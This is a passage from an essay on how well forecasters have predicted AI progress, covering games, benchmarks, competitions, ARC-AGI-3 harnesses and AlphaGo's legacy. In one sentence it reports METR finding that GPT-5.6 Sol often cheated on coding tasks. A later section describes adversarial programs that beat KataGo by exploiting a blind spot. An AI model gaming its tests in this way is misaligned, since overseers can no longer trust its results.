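### Separating the work that a computer can check

A forecaster can use the record on games to adjust forecasts only for the parts of general AI that resemble games. Suppose someone expects AI to do all checkable work in 4 years and all other intellectual work in 12. General AI requires both, so the forecast for it is 12 years. Applying the Go ratio of 0.43 to the checkable work shortens that part of the forecast to 1.7 years but leaves the forecast for general AI at 12.

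The correction matters only if automating the checkable work speeds up the rest. Suppose it doubles the speed of all remaining progress. The original forecast becomes 4 + (12 − 4) ÷ 2 = 8 years, and the corrected one 1.7 + (12 − 1.7) ÷ 2 ≈ 6.9 years. Correcting the forecast for game-like work by more than two years therefore moves the forecast for general AI by about one year. The change would be larger if AI developers could make most of their progress by improving automatic scores, and smaller if they depended on the judgment that the agents lacked. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of the leading companies' work is of each kind.

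## Using benchmarks and competitions instead of games

The record of game forecasts covers about a dozen milestones over sixty years, and most of the forecasters gave a date without a probability. Since 2021, researchers have gathered forecasts that are easier to score. They choose the forecasters and the wording in advance, ask for probabilities, and publish the results whether or not the forecasts were accurate. Most of these forecasts are about *benchmarks*, which are standard sets of problems with a scoring rule, and a few are about competitions that people also enter.

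### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) over four months in 2022. Its 169 forecasters included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts (Hadshar 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). They refined their forecasts in teams and wrote out their reasons, and the Institute rewarded both accuracy and good reasoning.

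The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the results of its accuracy report. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes, including four about AI performance. Three of these used benchmarks: MATH, a set of contest problems; MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from high school to postgraduate level; and QuALITY, a test of reading long passages. The fourth question was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

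| Result | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' squared error is (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95 and the experts' is 0.84, compared with 0.25 for someone who said 50%. Part of the rise on the other three tests could come from *contamination*, where test questions or their answers get into a model's training data. Contamination can't explain the Olympiad result, because the organisers set new problems every year. Both groups had thought that result the least likely of the four.

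All four errors were in the same direction as Coulom's error about Go, but they are weaker evidence than four independent errors would be. If the forecasters' medians had been sound and the questions independent, there would have been a one-in-sixteen chance of all four results beating the median. The actual chance was higher because better language models raised the scores on all four questions, which made them far from independent.

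The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI, perhaps because they expected faster progress in their own field. Climate experts also expected faster progress in theirs, but this made them less accurate. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured from the air, the experts forecast 0.60 million tonnes a year, the superforecasters forecast 0.32, and the actual amount was 0.01. Across all short-run questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate.

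Individual forecasters also failed to beat a formula that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but even the median did not clearly beat the formula. This supports trend extrapolation more directly than the Go forecasts do, because the formula and the people were tested on the same questions. However, the Institute points out that many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, for which a simple formula is hard to beat.

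### A score that changed in one day

*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) describes an earlier contest. In August 2021, Steinhardt's research group commissioned professional forecasters on Hypermind, a forecasting platform, to predict the best scores on four benchmarks as of June 30 in each of the next four years.

For June 2022, forecasters predicted a score of 12.7% on MATH, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU they predicted 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. Progress was also somewhat faster than they expected on recognising actions in videos, but slower on classifying images altered to fool the program. This last test measures reliability, which matters more for practical use than a high score on ordinary images.

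The 50.3% result on MATH came out on the day the forecasts fell due. Until then the best score had been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high if the deadline had been a day earlier. When scores on a benchmark improve in jumps, a one-day difference in the deadline can determine whether a forecast is too high or too low, so a single date is a poor test of a forecaster.

The same forecasters predicted that the best score on the MATH benchmark would be just over 50% in June 2025. If we treat that as a forecast of when the score would reach 50%, they predicted a wait of about 3.9 years. The actual wait was 0.9 years, so the error ratio (actual wait divided by predicted wait) was about 0.23. Coulom's ratio for Go was 0.18. By the end of 2024 the best MATH score was 94.8%, according to Metaculus' *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021).

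Forecasters made smaller errors after seeing how far off their earlier forecasts had been. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compares the results with forecasts Steinhardt made in July 2022. The MATH score reached 69.6%, slightly lower than he had expected, while the MMLU score was slightly higher. Metaculus did about as well as he did. He ranked the tournament's AI experts next, then its superforecasters, and Hypermind last. The superforecasters initially gave the MATH score only a 5% chance of exceeding 55% in 2024, because they had missed the news that it had already reached 50%. Some forecasting errors that look like bad judgment about AI therefore came from not checking the latest score.

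### The expert panel of 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and superforecasters, among others. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports the panel's forecasts from November and December 2025 for the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected the best model to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, almost five years earlier than the median expert expected.

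The score reflects 5 problems solved out of 15, according to a comment under the Institute's post, which adds that earlier models had between them already solved three. A model able to solve 14% of such problems would solve at least five out of 15 about 5% of the time, so luck is an unlikely but possible explanation. The benchmark's organisers keep adding problems to limit contamination, as *LiveCodeBench Pro* explains, so scores on later sets may be lower. But the panel's question was about the best accuracy achieved, and the Institute says the question will resolve at 33% or higher.

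The median also hides a lot of disagreement. A quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. It is therefore imprecise to say that the experts were wrong, because some of them expected this result.

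### Forecasts of practical use

No tournament has collected forecasts of driverless cars as systematically, so the best-known errors come from individual promises. In October 2016 Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and the company missed that deadline. Like Simon's forecast for chess, this was a real forecast that people remember because it failed. Musk also had a financial incentive to be optimistic because he was selling the cars.

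Such forecasts are hard to score even when someone finds them. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. Someone who had predicted driverless cars by 2020 could claim success, but a critic could reply that nobody could buy one and that people in most cities couldn't use one.

A better-documented error comes from robotics, where the 2016 survey's forecast date for folding laundry was too early. Most of the forecasts about effects on jobs are for dates that have not yet arrived. The median expert on the Institute's panel expects people with at most a year's experience to remain about 7% of new hires at the top 15 technology companies until 2040, compared with 15% in 2019 and 2023. Some panellists attributed the low share to AI and others to the wider economy, so even an accurate forecast would not show that the forecaster had understood AI's effect.

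These cases suggest that test scores arrive sooner than forecast and practical use later. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel similarly proposed that AI becomes impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* quotes him and provides a test of this idea, because its 421 forecasters predicted both test scores and practical use for the end of 2025. The last column below shows the actual rise divided by the predicted rise, so a figure above 1 means that the forecasters predicted too small a rise.

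| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Result | Actual rise ÷ predicted rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.8 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
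| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 2.3 |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.2 |

The pattern mostly does not hold in this test. Forecasts for three of the five benchmarks were close, and the largest underestimate was of revenue, which measures use of AI. The forecasters had started from an out-of-date revenue figure, but Epoch AI calculates that even with the correct figure, the growth rates many of them expected would have produced a forecast of at most about $19 billion.

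The benchmark scores may not have surprised the survey's forecasters because they already expected fast progress. The AI Digest, which ran the survey, recruited them mainly through its newsletter and social media, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030. The tournament's superforecasters expected slower progress and badly underestimated the scores. Whether benchmark results arrive earlier than forecast therefore depends partly on who makes the forecasts.

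The pattern still holds in a weaker form. Revenue measures how much people pay for AI, not how much more work they finish with it. Demirer and colleagues found that coding activity grew much faster than software releases. Forecasters who expect AI to spread slowly could therefore still be right about output, even though they have been wrong about sales.

Mistakes in the benchmarks also affect the scoring. OpenAI later audited 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-Bench Verified and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had tests that reject correct solutions (The Decoder, *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*). A model that solved every other problem would score around 84%, so reaching the median forecast of 88% probably required memorised answers.

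### ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made of games

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark made up of games. The ARC Prize Foundation built 135 small visual games for it, 25 public and 110 hidden, according to *Schema*. Each game has exact rules and an automatic score, like chess, but *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that players receive no instructions and must work out both the rules and the goal. Developers can't train a program for years on the hidden games the way DeepMind trained AlphaGo on Go. The foundation reports record scores only on hidden sets, a policy that *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes for earlier versions of the benchmark.

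The score depends on how many actions the AI needs compared with people. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. For each level it completes, the AI earns

weight × (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

with the squared term capped at 1.15. The sum, divided by the total weight of all the levels, gives the score for the game, which can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. In a game with five levels, the weights add up to 15. An AI that finishes all five but takes twice as many actions as people scores (½)² = 25%. An AI that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) ÷ 15 = 40%. A low score can therefore hide a complete solution.

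When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.50%, according to the April revision of the foundation's paper. By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%. In September, the foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two *harnesses*, the software around a model that controls its tools and what it remembers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's model and lets the model choose what notes to keep. The score was 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which uses features OpenAI designed to preserve the model's earlier reasoning.

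Many reports compared the 99.9% with 7.8% for OpenAI's previous model. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so 7.8% is fairly compared with 62.7%. The harness affected the score more than reasoning effort did. With the Provider Adapter and reasoning effort set to none, Astra still scored 96.7%.

The choice of harness matters to a forecaster only at some thresholds. In June 2026 Manifold's *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?*, a small play-money market, gave a 52% chance that a model would reach 50% before January 2027. Astra did so in September with either harness. A forecast that a model would reach 90% before January would already be right with one harness but still open with the other. The market also had to adopt the organisers' new, more generous scoring rules in April.

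The organisers also misjudged their own benchmark. Before launch, they expected AI to need many more actions than people even when it solved a game, but with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. They do not consider Astra general AI, because the games have fixed, closed-ended rules and goals. They had said before any model did well that a near-perfect score would not prove that a model was general AI.

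### The Atari game in a forecast of general AI

A game milestone also appears inside one of the most widely quoted forecasts of general AI. Metaculus asks when the first "weakly general" AI will appear, and its question requires a single system to do four things:

1. Pass a modest Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell it from a person by conversation.
2. Work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, in a test known as the Winograd schema challenge.
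3. Score as well as the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam.
4. Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 of its rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

In February 2026 the academic Ethan Mollick wrote that AI had reportedly met the first three requirements and only the game was left, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). But he credited them to three different models, GPT-4.5, GPT-3 and GPT-4, and the question requires a single system to meet them all. A trader on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* had bet against 2025 because of the game and the single-system requirement.

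The forecast date has moved back and forth by decades:

| When forecast | Median date for weakly general AI |
|---|---|
| Early 2020 | About 2051 |
| July 2023 | January 2026 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 |
| Later in 2026 | September 2027 |

The first two dates come from the Lifeboat Foundation's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023), and the others from Metaculus itself. If the latest median proves right, Metaculus's 2020 forecast will have been much too late, with an error ratio of about 0.25, and its 2023 forecast too early, with a ratio of about 1.7.

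The delay since January 2026 may be weak evidence about general AI. Companies that sell AI to offices have little reason to train it on an old platform game, so the question has the same problem as forecasts for neglected games. In 2018, forecasters on Metaculus' *When will an AI achieve competency in the Atari classic Montezuma's Revenge?* (2017) expected competence at the game by June 2019, but they did not have to consider whether the same program could also pass the SAT.

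The 2022 tournament copied this feature. Its question about "advanced AI" also required the system to learn *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours, as Hadshar notes. The superforecasters' median date was 2060 and the AI experts' was 2046, but neither is a forecast of office automation alone.

### When two competitions disagree

Competitions against people avoid some of the flaws of benchmarks, because the organisers set new problems for both people and AI. The result can still depend on which competition is chosen, and forecasting has two. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model tested had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). The statistician Nate Silver had predicted that AI would take 10 to 15 years to match top forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen predicted one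 or two.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* supported Cowen's side of the argument. But *FutureEval spring results* reported that professional forecasters were still ahead of the bots in a Metaculus contest on events from January to May 2026. Both results could be correct, because the dates, questions and human opponents differed. A forecast that AI will "match the best forecasters" therefore has to specify the contest.

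### Which record to use

| Class | Number of cases | Clarity of resolution | Contamination | Investment | Closeness to general AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | About a dozen since 1957 | High once the match and the rules are fixed | Low, since each match is new | Often little until one team arrives | Low |
| Benchmarks | Dozens, with new results every month | Exact scores, but the harness and faulty questions can change them | High for public questions, lower for hidden ones | Heavy, because companies advertise their scores | Moderate for intellectual work with checkable answers |
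| Competitions | A few each year | High within one contest, lower across contests | Low if the problems are new | Heavy for famous contests | Similar to benchmarks |
| Deployment | Few with a clear date | Low, because "in use" has many meanings | Not a problem | Heavy, but law and customers also set the pace | High if the definition includes doing jobs |

Benchmarks are the best guide to next year's test scores, and a forecaster should start from the current score and its trend. The tournament and the panel are reasons to give high scores more probability, though the 2025 survey is a reason not to raise every forecast. Earlier competitions are a closer comparison for an event such as a first gold medal, and a competition result is harder to dismiss because the problems are new.

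Games remain the better evidence about forecasts of events ten or more years away, since most benchmark forecasts with known outcomes covered only one to three years. Sarma and colleagues recommend more tournaments on events six to 24 months away, partly to find leading indicators for longer forecasts. These tournaments would provide many more cases, but the evidence so far suggests they would be little help in choosing which long-range forecasters to trust. The Institute found almost no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks. In the 2025 survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

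Deployment is the right reference class for definitions of general AI that depend on cost, such as HLMI, but not for those that require only the ability. The tournament asked whether Nick Bostrom will affirm that general AI exists, with a first deadline in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that he will do so by then, and domain experts gave 9%, although only five domain experts answered.

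## Judging what a game victory shows about other abilities

When a program beats the best humans at a game, people want to know what else AI will soon be able to do. A forecaster could have dated AlphaGo's victory correctly and still have been wrong about what would follow from it. Three questions help in judging a victory:

1. Does the same trained system do anything else?
2. Does the same method work elsewhere without redesign?
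3. Does the result hold against unusual opponents or conditions?

If the trained system also does other things well, that is direct evidence of broad ability. If only the method works on other tasks, the victory is evidence about what developers can build next, but they will have to train a new system for each task. If an unusual opponent can easily beat the system, the system has learned something narrower than its results suggested, even within the game.

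### General methods and general systems

The day before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, Brundage distinguished general methods for building narrow systems from general methods for building general systems. Developers can apply the first kind to many tasks, but each program it produces does only one of them, whereas the second kind would produce a single program that does many. He thought progress so far had mostly been of the first kind. DeepMind and others had applied deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward, to Atari games, robots and dialogue with little tuning by hand. But a general system would also have to use what it learned on one task to do another, and research on that had not yet had its "Atari/AlphaGo moment".

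AlphaGo's method was also less general than DeepMind's Hassabis suggested when he contrasted its general-purpose techniques with Deep Blue's specialised ones. Its search used some hand-coded features of Go, and researchers who knew the game well had designed its training. Brundage would have been more impressed if DeepMind had got the same result by applying its existing Atari program to Go.

He said he would raise his estimate of how general the methods were if a program reached similar strength by playing only against itself, or if the same kinds of network achieved superhuman play at other games. Because he named these results beforehand, readers can check his judgment against what happened.

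### The first-step fallacy

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel coined the term "first-step fallacy", and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made it a standard criticism of AI. Dreyfus defined it as the claim that AI research has been moving along a continuum ending in true AI, so any improvement in a program, however trivial, counts as progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

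Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, gave several examples of early success followed by unexpected difficulty. Researchers on machine translation soon built mechanical dictionaries, and five American government agencies then spent about $16 million on translation over ten years without getting a good translator. Bar-Hillel argued that the researchers had solved many problems quickly because those were the simplest, and the few that remained were very hard. Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved school geometry theorems, wrote in 1960 that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory three years later. Dreyfus counted this as the first AI prediction with a deadline short enough for it to have already failed completely.

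The argument has three steps:

1. A program succeeds at the easy part of a task.
2. Its makers assume that the hard part differs only in degree.
3. If the hard part needs a different kind of processing, improving the program will not reach it.

This is a good reason not to measure the distance to general AI by counting successes. But it doesn't show which successes lead nowhere, because some first steps do have a second. To tell them apart, Dreyfus needed a theory of what computers could do, and he sorted intelligent activities into four areas:

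| Area | Examples | Dreyfus's view of what computers could do |
|---|---|---|
| Simple association | Memory games, word-by-word translation | Suitable for computers |
| Simple formal tasks | Noughts and crosses, checkers | Suitable for computers |
| Complex formal tasks | Chess, Go | Possible only to a small extent |
| Everyday, non-formal activity | Riddles, translating natural language | Impossible for digital computers |

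Dreyfus put the limit on what computers could do in the wrong place. He expected a chess program that judged positions by fixed definitions to play crudely, but Deep Blue beat Kasparov with search and a scoring formula. Computers now also translate natural language. Muehlhauser, who found the 1965 critique largely correct and impressive in hindsight, points out that by "digital computer" Dreyfus often meant a computer programmed with the techniques of his time. Dreyfus also quoted Claude Shannon's suggestion that translation might need a machine in which no single component has a simple, easily described function. That fairly describes a neural network, so this defence works for translation but not for chess, where the kind of program Dreyfus doubted was enough to beat Kasparov.

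### Mitchell's four fallacies

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell extended this criticism to modern AI in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), which describes four mistakes that make people overconfident about progress.

The first-step fallacy assumes that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. Mitchell's examples include descriptions of Deep Blue as the first step of an AI revolution and of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as a step towards general intelligence. The GPT-3 example now looks weak, because developers extended the same approach with larger networks and more text and got single systems that write code, translate and answer questions. The description of GPT-3 may have been a guess at the time, but it was a better guess than the one about Deep Blue because GPT-3's method could be extended.

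Mitchell also uses Moravec's paradox to warn against assuming that whatever is hard for people is hard for machines. DeepMind's researchers called Go one of "the most challenging of domains", and Mitchell cites the psychologist Gary Marcus's reply that charades is much harder for AI, although people find it easy. If she is right, beating a champion at a difficult game shows little about whether a machine can do what any child can. But the list of things that are hard for machines keeps changing. In mid-2021, about a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared, Mitchell listed holding a conversation among the hardest. She put translation among the easier ones, although Dreyfus had thought it impossible for computers. Anyone who reclassifies each task as easy for machines once a machine can do it will never find evidence against Moravec's paradox.

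A third source of confusion is what the AI researcher Drew McDermott called "wishful mnemonics" in 1976. He complained that programmers gave part of a program a name like UNDERSTAND and then believed that it understood. He suggested they call it G0034 instead and see whether they could still convince anyone that it did. Mitchell finds the same habit in David Silver's remark that AlphaGo "thought" it would win, and in the naming of "reading comprehension" tests on which a model can score well by exploiting statistical shortcuts. But a flattering name is not evidence that the ability is missing. To find out whether it is, a tester has to change the conditions so that the shortcut stops working.

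Finally, Mitchell criticises the assumption that intelligence is all in the brain. Research on *embodied cognition* suggests that people's abstract thinking depends on the systems they use to perceive, move and feel, so a program without a body may lack something that general intelligence needs. But this research is about people, and a machine might gain the same ability another way. Language models have since solved olympiad mathematics problems without a body, so at least some abstract work doesn't require one. This is much weaker evidence about common sense or physical work.

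All four mistakes would lead people to expect general AI too soon. Mitchell doesn't discuss mistakes in the other direction, such as assuming that a program's method is narrow because the program is narrow. Her list is therefore useful for checking an enthusiastic claim about a victory, but it doesn't help readers avoid dismissing such a claim too quickly.

### Watson after *Jeopardy!*

IBM's program Watson beat two of the most successful champions of the American television quiz *Jeopardy!* in February 2011. Mitchell quotes a top IBM executive as saying that Watson could read all the world's health-care texts in seconds. IBM later described the system as "a first step into cognitive systems", and it claimed on its website that Watson understood context and nuance in seven languages.

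Winning the quiz did not show that Watson could judge which treatment a patient needed. Each clue had a short answer that the organisers already knew, and the host announced at once whether a reply was right. Doctors often work from incomplete records and disagree about the best treatment, and the results may take months to appear. Finding likely answers in a large collection of text could still help them.

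IBM and its partners had to build new systems for medicine. MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent about $62 million on one meant to advise on cancer treatment, and shelved it in 2016 without putting it into clinical use. In 2022 IBM sold Watson Health's data and analytics business to Francisco Partners, an investment firm.

Hospital projects can also fail because of bad contracts or incompatible records, so these failures don't reflect the technology alone. But anyone could have seen in 2011 that the evidence was thin. The trained system had only played one game, and nobody had shown that the method worked in medicine. Words like "read" and "understands" made it sound as if IBM had already shown this.

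### From AlphaGo to language models

The method behind AlphaGo spread much further, and its history starts earlier. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) mentions Richard Sutton's 1988 technique for learning to predict future rewards and a program that used it to teach itself backgammon in the early 1990s. More than twenty years passed before a program that learned only from its own games mastered Go. Someone who asked in 2000 whether the backgammon method worked elsewhere would have found little sign of it, so a method that hasn't worked elsewhere may still do so later.

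| System | What it kept from earlier systems | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Neural networks, tree search and self-play | Learned from random play, without human games |
| AlphaZero (2017) | The same learning method | Learned chess and shogi as well as Go |
| MuZero (2019) | Tree search and learning from its own play | Planned with a learned model instead of given rules, and also played Atari games |
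| AlphaProof (2024) | AlphaZero's learning and search | A language model, formal mathematics and human proofs to start from |
| Language models trained by reinforcement learning (from 2024) | Trial and error with a reward | Earlier training on a huge body of human text, and reasoning in words |

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero produced both results that Brundage had named. AlphaZero's method worked for both Go and chess without redesign, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the one that played Go could not play chess. AlphaZero was therefore a better general method for building narrow systems.

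AlphaProof applied the method outside games. According to Silver and Sutton, it began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more using a program that checks proofs. They call it the first program to win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Hassabis says, more carefully, that it reached silver-medal standard together with a second system, AlphaGeometry 2. The method still relied on an automatic score, as it had in Go.

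The connection with today's language models is looser. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to reason by rewarding it for solving problems, without showing it how, which resembles the way AlphaZero learned. But unlike AlphaZero, which needed no human examples, DeepSeek's model had already learned from human text. Hassabis writes that the latest Gemini models use "some of the techniques" from AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and that Gemini reached the olympiad's gold-medal standard in 2025 with an approach inspired by AlphaGo. He doesn't say which techniques, so outsiders can't tell how much of the original method remains.

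He also credits AlphaGo's success with leading to AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won him a share of a Nobel Prize. AlphaFold 2 learned mainly from protein structures that scientists had already determined, and it did not use self-play. AlphaGo may have given DeepMind the confidence and staff to attempt the problem, which is different from supplying the method.

Current models got their breadth mainly from training on text, which AlphaGo Zero had shown a Go program did not need. Silver and Sutton accept this. They write that programs trained in simulators did not move from closed problems with a single precise reward to open-ended ones, and that researchers largely abandoned methods that learn from experience once human text offered a quicker route to general-purpose systems. In 2016 Brundage asked whether anyone should be surprised if Google soon announced a personal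 assistant with great skill in language, trained on huge datasets and with deep reinforcement learning, and he found the question difficult to answer. Such assistants arrived several years later, but he could not have predicted when from AlphaGo's victory alone.

### Beating superhuman Go programs

KataGo is an open-source Go program that learned by self-play, much as AlphaZero did, and is far stronger than any human. In 2022 researchers trained a second program, an *adversary*, solely to find ways of beating it. In its most successful strategy, the adversary surrounds a group of KataGo's stones that forms a closed ring, and KataGo does not respond until it is too late to save them.

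Giving KataGo more time to search did not remove the weakness. Wang and colleagues (2022) report in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that the attack could succeed even when KataGo used up to ten million steps of search per move. A Go expert on their team learned to carry out the attack without a computer and convincingly beat a range of superhuman programs, so the weakness was not unique to KataGo.

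KataGo's developers tried to fix it by *adversarial training*, which means adding positions from the attacks to the games the program learns from. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes what happened next:

1. The researchers adapted an earlier adversary to attack the KataGo version of December 2023. It won 65% of games when KataGo used 4,096 steps of search per move.
2. In February 2024 the developer added positions from this attack to the training data, along with positions from a different one that tricks KataGo into giving away two stones.
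3. The researchers adapted their adversary again. Against the version of May 2024 it won 56% of games, although KataGo now used 65,536 steps.

The later adversary won less often than the original had against a KataGo without this training. The researchers think the defence makes attacks harder and may make them less varied, but it has not removed the weakness.

These results show a limit of ratings as well. The usual Elo formula converts a win rate *p* into a lead of 400 × log₁₀(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) points. A 65% win rate gives

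400 × log₁₀(0.65 ÷ 0.35) ≈ 108 points

so a rating based only on those games would put the adversary above KataGo. But it had learned to exploit one program's weakness, and its results against KataGo would not predict how it did against a human professional. Elo ratings place all players on a single scale of strength, and an unusual strategy can break that assumption.

KataGo does not learn between games, so the same trick will keep working until its developers retrain it. A human champion who lost a large ring of stones this way would watch for it in the next game. The researchers did train their adversary against a fixed copy of KataGo, and human champions might turn out to have exploitable habits too if anyone could play millions of practice games against frozen copies of them. But the expert who beat KataGo by hand needed no such practice once he knew the trick.

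Programs still beat the best humans in ordinary play, so none of this changes the date of the Go milestone. But it weakens the inference that they understand Go as the best humans do. Players who know when a group of stones is in danger can apply that knowledge to a ring of stones they have never seen. If a program can lack such basic knowledge after millions of games, a good average score in medicine or driving is poor evidence of how a system will handle rare cases.

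### The dispute over learning from experience

Silver and Sutton argue that the method behind the game programs is about to become central to AI again:

1. Models that imitate people can't get far beyond what people already know, and in mathematics, coding and science the supply of useful human data is running out.
2. An agent that learns from the results of its own actions generates new data, which improves as the agent does.
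3. AlphaProof and DeepSeek's model show that this works outside games.
4. The world offers many other signals to learn from, such as exam results, heart rates, profits and energy use.
5. Agents that learn from these signals over months or years will therefore surpass people in many fields.

The main question is whether signals like these can replace the exact score of a game. The successes in mathematics don't settle this, because a computer could check the answers. An agent that learns to lower someone's resting heart rate might do so in a way that harms them. Silver and Sutton propose combining several signals, such as heart rate, sleep and steps taken, and adjusting the combination based on whether the user is satisfied. They admit that this doesn't guarantee the agent will pursue what the user wants. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on coding tasks, which suggests that imperfect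 scores cause problems even in software, where checking is comparatively easy.

Learning from the world is also slow. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that nobody can complete a drug trial overnight, and they think such delays may naturally limit how fast AI can improve itself.

At AlphaGo's tenth anniversary in March 2026, DeepMind's Hassabis wrote that AlphaGo's victory began the modern era of AI and showed that the system's techniques were ready for real scientific problems. He expects general AI to combine Gemini's models of the world, AlphaGo's search and planning, and specialised tools. He told Fast Company Middle East (2026) that games are useful for research because they are "a microcosm of something important in real life" that people can practise many times.

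Hassabis's examples vary in how well they support this. AlphaEvolve, which searches for better algorithms, found a new way to multiply matrices, but a computer can check such a result just as it can check a proof. DeepMind's "AI co-scientist" is a closer test because its task was open-ended. It analyzed decades of published work and arrived at a hypothesis about antimicrobial resistance that researchers at Imperial College London had taken years to develop and confirm. But this is one success chosen by the company that built the system, and Hassabis does not report how many of its other hypotheses were wrong.

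Hassabis also limits his own claim, describing DeepMind's scientific models as highly specialised. AlphaGo's most famous move, the 37th of its second game against Lee Sedol, surprised professionals and helped it win, but Hassabis writes that true invention would mean creating a game as deep as Go. By that standard, the victory did not demonstrate the kind of creativity that general AI would need.

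Some critics object to the language of these arguments. In the blog post *Entry #3*, the developer Gerard Sans accuses Silver and Sutton of using speculative terms and ignoring serious difficulties. Mitchell's warning about wishful names also applies to "experience", since an agent that receives a number after each action may not learn what a person would from the same events. But the method could work whatever its supporters call it. The rejected research papers that Kirgis and colleagues studied are a stronger objection. The agents in that experiment had plenty of opportunity to learn from their own results but still abandoned promising ideas too early. However, the experiment does not test Silver and Sutton's central claim, because they propose agents that keep training as they work, and these agents did not.

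### When people read too much or too little into a victory

People have overestimated game-playing programs by assuming that a program that wins has the abilities a person would need to win. Early researchers did this with chess, and IBM did it with Watson. In both cases the program had succeeded at one task, and the claim that it had wider abilities was based on how people do that task. Success at a second, quite different task would have been much better evidence than a more impressive win at the first.

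The opposite mistake is to judge a method only by what the winning program can do. In 2016 AlphaGo could play only Go, but its method was useful beyond board games, and by 2024 AlphaProof had used it to reach medal standard in mathematics. Brundage avoided both mistakes. He gave the victory less weight because of the effort and hardware behind it, and he doubted that it brought general systems much closer, but he took the method seriously and named results that would change his mind.

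People could also overestimate and underestimate AlphaGo at the same time. Someone who expected self-play alone to lead to general AI would have been right that the method had a future, but would have missed that it lacked training on human text, which is where broad ability came from.

General-purpose models now win some games. GPT-6 Astra, for example, did well on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, and it also writes code and answers questions, so its result is better evidence of broad ability than AlphaGo's was. But because those games have fixed goals, the result is still weak evidence about work that starts with deciding what the goal should be.

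## Deciding how far one milestone should move a forecast

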